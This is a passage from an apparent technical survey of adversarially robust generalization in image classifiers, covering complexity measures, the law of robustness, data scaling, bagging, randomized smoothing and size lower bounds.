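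Among networks trained without early stopping to a low loss, the flatter ones had larger gaps, which counts against one of the rival accounts of robust overfitting. The measure most consistently related to the gap was the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps, even at similar training loss, and this also held for more than 100 published networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. None of the bounds discussed so far predicts this, and those that limit how fast a network's output can change would suggest the opposite.

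No measure worked in every set-up. When only the optimizer changed, path norm had an average τ of 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69, so in many set-ups the ranking was reversed. How the networks are grouped also matters, since Kim and colleagues report a τ of 0.68 for path norm in a separate analysis that also took training loss into account. The main study used only ResNet-type networks, and attacks stronger than PGD might change the gaps. A year later, *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) still described finding a reliable measure as a challenge.

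*Position* (2025) makes a similar criticism of measures for ordinary generalization. Modest changes in network size, optimizer or stopping rule barely affect test accuracy, so they should barely affect a good measure either, but many measures fail this check. The check does not carry over directly to robust learning, because the robust gap varies greatly with the training set-up. A good measure of the robust gap has to track this variation, which is harder than staying constant.

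### The law of robustness on MNIST

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved the law of robustness, a lower bound on a model's Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which its output changes with its input. For a broad family of input distributions, a model with p weights that fits n noisy training labels on N-dimensional inputs must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nN/p). A smooth fit therefore requires about nN weights, far more than fitting the labels alone. For CIFAR-10, nN is about 154 million, roughly four times the number of weights in WRN-28-10. Wu and colleagues proved in 2023 that for arbitrary bounded distributions the constant may have to grow like n^(1/N) however many weights the model has.

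More and colleagues compared these two laws on MNIST in February 2026. They trained small convolutional networks with ten widths, from about 25,000 to 2.4 million weights, on ten sample sizes from 1,000 to 10,000. They used ordinary training, without attacks, and stopped once the test loss had not improved for ten epochs. They estimated the Lipschitz constant as the largest difference between a network's outputs on two training images, divided by the distance between the images. They squashed the outputs to lie between −1 and 1 and treated the images as having 10 effective dimensions instead of 784.

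| | Growth with n | Growth with p |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | n^0.5 | p^(−0.5) |
| Wu and colleagues | n^0.1 | none |
| measured | n^0.16 | p^0.03 |

Over the range of widths, the first law allows the constant to fall almost tenfold, but the measured value rose by about 15%. The fit explains only 31% of the variation. It favours the second law, but this may be a result of the estimation method. If a network outputs values near −1 or 1 on every training image, the steepest slope comes from the closest pair of images with different labels, whatever the width. The smallest distance among n random points in 10 dimensions shrinks like n^(−0.2), so the estimate could grow like n^0.2 because of the images alone. Both laws are lower bounds, so a network whose Lipschitz constant does not fall with width violates neither.

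The experiment did not measure robust error, so it gives no correlation between smoothness and robust generalization. The link between them comes from a theorem by More and colleagues. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, taking the worst case over U(x) at most doubles the Rademacher complexity of the squared loss. This holds because the highest and lowest values that such a function reaches within distance r of x are themselves functions of x with the same Lipschitz constant, and the worst squared error is the squared error of one of the two.

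This agrees with the deep-network bounds, in which robust and ordinary complexity are nearly the same. In both cases, the complexity of the loss class can't by itself explain why robust generalization gaps are so much larger than ordinary ones in practice.

### How much did more data help?

Extra data helps in practice, as it does in the Gaussian models. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues used a much larger network and a lot of synthetic data to reach 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, up from a best of about 66% two years earlier. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reached about 60% on ImageNet with pixel shifts of up to 4/255, up from 38%. They used a large transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to each other.

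Robust error falls much more slowly with added data than in the theorems. The early-stopped CIFAR-10 network of 2020 was trained on 50,000 images and had a robust error of 43%. A similar network trained in 2026 on synthetic images used 50 million images and had a robust error of 33%, which is lower by a factor of 1.3. If the error shrank like 1/√n, a thousandfold increase in data would cut it by a factor of 32, whereas the observed drop corresponds to n^(−0.04). The comparison is rough, because training methods also improved and the 2026 network was tested with a stronger attack.

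Part of the difference may arise because synthetic images are not draws from P. In the Gaussian model of Carmon and colleagues, n inputs of which a fraction α is relevant help only as much as α²n relevant ones. If 3% of the synthetic images were relevant, 50 million of them would help only as much as 45,000 relevant images. Some of the error may also be impossible to remove. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws for network size, data size and data quality, and predicted from them that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. In a small test, they estimated that people also reach only about 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels.

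If this is right, the assumption that labels stay constant throughout U(x) fails for about one CIFAR-10 image in ten at the usual radius. The problem would then be agnostic, and the best possible robust risk would be well above zero. Even after subtracting 10 points of unavoidable error from both figures, the remaining error fell by a factor of only about 1.5.

### Do votes of robust networks do better?

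The 2026 bagging theorems suggest adversarially training several networks on different parts of the data and taking a vote. Both papers are theoretical, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether such a vote would improve robust generalization or reduce robust overfitting in practice.

The most relevant earlier experiment, by Grefenstette and colleagues (2018), compared ways to use more computation in adversarial training. A group of small networks was more robust than one large network that used the same total computation, but only if they attacked and trained the group as a single model. Combining separately trained networks, as bagging does, did not provide the gain. Training the group jointly is closer to running RERM once on a larger class than to bagging, so the theorems do not cover the method that worked.

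The proofs also show why training the voters separately may improve robustness little. A vote errs only where at least half of the voters mislabel the same perturbation z. Suppose three networks each have a robust error of 33%. If they always fail on different perturbations, their vote makes no robust errors. If each pair fails together on a separate set of images, the vote can have a robust error of up to 49%. If all three fail on the same z for the same images, the vote gains nothing. The theorem's proof rules out widespread shared errors using the fact that each voter is robustly correct on all its own training examples. Adversarially trained networks do not satisfy this condition when training stops early to prevent robust overfitting. Attacks that fool one network also often fool another trained on similar data, which suggests that practical networks are closer to the case where all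 three fail together.

A fair experiment would have to attack the vote itself, because perturbations found for single networks would make it look more robust than it is. It would also have to compare the vote with a single wider network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may be a form of overparameterization, since it adds capacity by combining models instead of enlarging one. They cite a result that large ensembles of random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained, are equivalent to a single wider model. If deep networks behave the same way, a wider network should match a bagged ensemble. Another result they cite does favour bagging, for least-squares regression. When each voter keeps a random subset of the examples, the vote avoids the sharp rise in error that occurs in single estimators when the number of weights is close to the number of examples.

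Giving each voter half the data may raise the error only slightly, from 33% to about 34% with the exponent of −0.04 from above. Montasser's guarantee also requires on the order of d* voters, which is far too many to train when the voters are networks. Nobody knows whether a handful would be enough on real images.

### Voting over noisy copies of the input

Randomized smoothing takes a vote at test time instead, using one network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and outputs the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives this label with probability p > 1/2, no Euclidean perturbation shorter than

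σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the corresponding number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. The proof is a worst-case argument over all classifiers with the same p. The one that is easiest to attack is a halfspace, and for a halfspace the formula is exact.

Unlike a local learner, smoothing uses the neighborhood of every test input. Its practical advantage is that its guarantee holds for any network and doesn't require solving RERM or bounding d.

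One can measure certified accuracy on held-out data. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true certified accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the measured value with probability at least 95%. This calculation uses no complexity measure. For an attack such as AutoAttack, the same calculation bounds only that attack's success rate.

Smoothing's guarantee takes more computing time and covers smaller perturbations. The original method used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. On ImageNet it certified 49% accuracy for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, but a shift of 4/255 in every pixel has length 6.1. The 49% and the 60% for pixel shifts therefore concern very different adversaries.

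### Can a network of practical size be robust at all?

Learning theory compares a learner with the best classifier in H, which may have a high robust risk. Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that a ReLU network may need a size exponential in the input dimension to generalize robustly, even when the two classes are well separated and a halfspace classifies every unperturbed input correctly. A moderately large network can still reach zero robust error on the training set.

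A simple version of the argument uses the number of networks that an architecture can represent.

1. Take the 2^33 corners of a cube with 33 coordinates, about 8.6 billion points, and give each corner a random label. For each corner, P generates one input, which has a 34th coordinate equal to +s for a positive label and −s for a negative one.
2. A halfspace that reads only the last coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs. But an adversary with radius s can set that coordinate to 0. A robust classifier must then know the label of every corner. Such a classifier exists, because distinct corners are at distance 1 and s can be small.
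3. A fixed network agrees with a random labeling on at least three quarters of the K corners with probability at most 2^(−0.189·K), where K is 2^33. This probability is about 2^(−1.6 billion).
4. The WRN-28-10 architecture can represent at most 2^(1.17 billion) networks. Almost every labeling therefore defeats all of them, and each has a robust risk of at least 1/4.

A network of the same size could still fit 50,000 of these examples robustly, so no training method could remove the large gap between its training and test error. More data would not help unless the network also grew. Li and colleagues also showed that if the inputs lie on a surface with k intrinsic dimensions, a network size exponential in k, rather than in N, is enough, though some exponential dependence on k is still necessary.

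The construction needs labels that vary without any pattern between neighbouring corners. Real images do not have such labels, so the construction does not show that current networks are too small. In experiments, wider networks have had lower robust error and the largest networks have the best results, which fits the idea that capacity limits robustness. However, larger networks are often easier to train, which could also explain these results.

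### Assumptions that fail in practice

| Assumption in the theorems | What happens in practice | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| RERM finds a classifier with the fewest robust errors | PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and early stopping leaves training errors | the counting argument for bagging no longer applies |
| the learner knows U | real attackers are not limited to a norm ball | the guarantee covers only the chosen set |
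| H is fixed before the data arrives | designers choose the architecture and stopping epoch after seeing results | small cost if they choose on held-out data |
| training and test data come from the same P | training images are synthetic, or conditions change after release | no guarantee for the new distribution |
| the label is the same throughout U(x) | some attacked images look like another class | the best possible robust risk is above zero |

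Choosing the class after seeing data is the least serious of these failures. If a designer picks the best of 1,344 networks by robust accuracy on 10,000 held-out images, a union bound shows that, with probability 95%, all the measured accuracies against a fixed attack are within 2.3 percentage points of their true values.

Inexact robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) is a more serious problem. If a voter errs on examples it was trained on, counting the omitted examples no longer bounds the errors. An agnostic guarantee allows training errors, but the learner must still find a classifier that makes as few as possible.

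The choice of the perturbation set U also limits the theory, and more training doesn't remove this limit. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that attacks on language models now use adversarial prompts, for which nobody has a simple description of the allowed changes. Even for images, a defence against pixel shifts may not withstand rotations.

Montasser points to PQ learning as a model for changes in the distribution. The learner receives labeled examples from P and unlabeled ones from an arbitrary test distribution Q, and it may abstain. It must make few errors on Q while rarely abstaining on P. It can succeed even if Q contains inputs unlike any in P, because it can abstain on those. An image classifier that must label every input can't handle them this way.

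### Researchers disagree about what the theory is for

Montasser draws a parallel between adversarially trained networks, which often fail on new data, and the theoretical result that every proper learner can fail. On this view, the theory identifies a cause of the networks' failure and suggests combining several classifiers as a remedy. Hanneke and Shaeiri also see using their result to develop better variants of adversarial training as a compelling direction. Their optimism has some support, because the bagging theorems treat RERM as a black box, so any better approximation to RERM would automatically improve them.

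One weakness of the parallel is that the class on which proper learners fail is contrived. A large gap in practice may instead come from too little data, noisy labels or the training procedure, and experiments so far do not suggest that properness is the cause.

Kim and colleagues found that some measures failed in broader tests after earlier studies had proposed them on the basis of a few networks and one training method. Boundary thickness, a version of the margin based on attacked images, tracked the robust generalization gap well under plain adversarial training but poorly once the comparison included TRADES. Kim and colleagues warn against calling one model better than another because it scores better on such a measure. The same warning applies to methods that train networks to improve a measure taken from a bound.

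The bounds leave out some of the choices that matter most to practitioners. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite experiments in which networks with smooth activation functions were more robust after adversarial training than networks with ReLU units. Changing the activation function does not change the number of weights or their stored precision, so the upper limit of 1.17 billion on the VC dimension is the same for both kinds of network.
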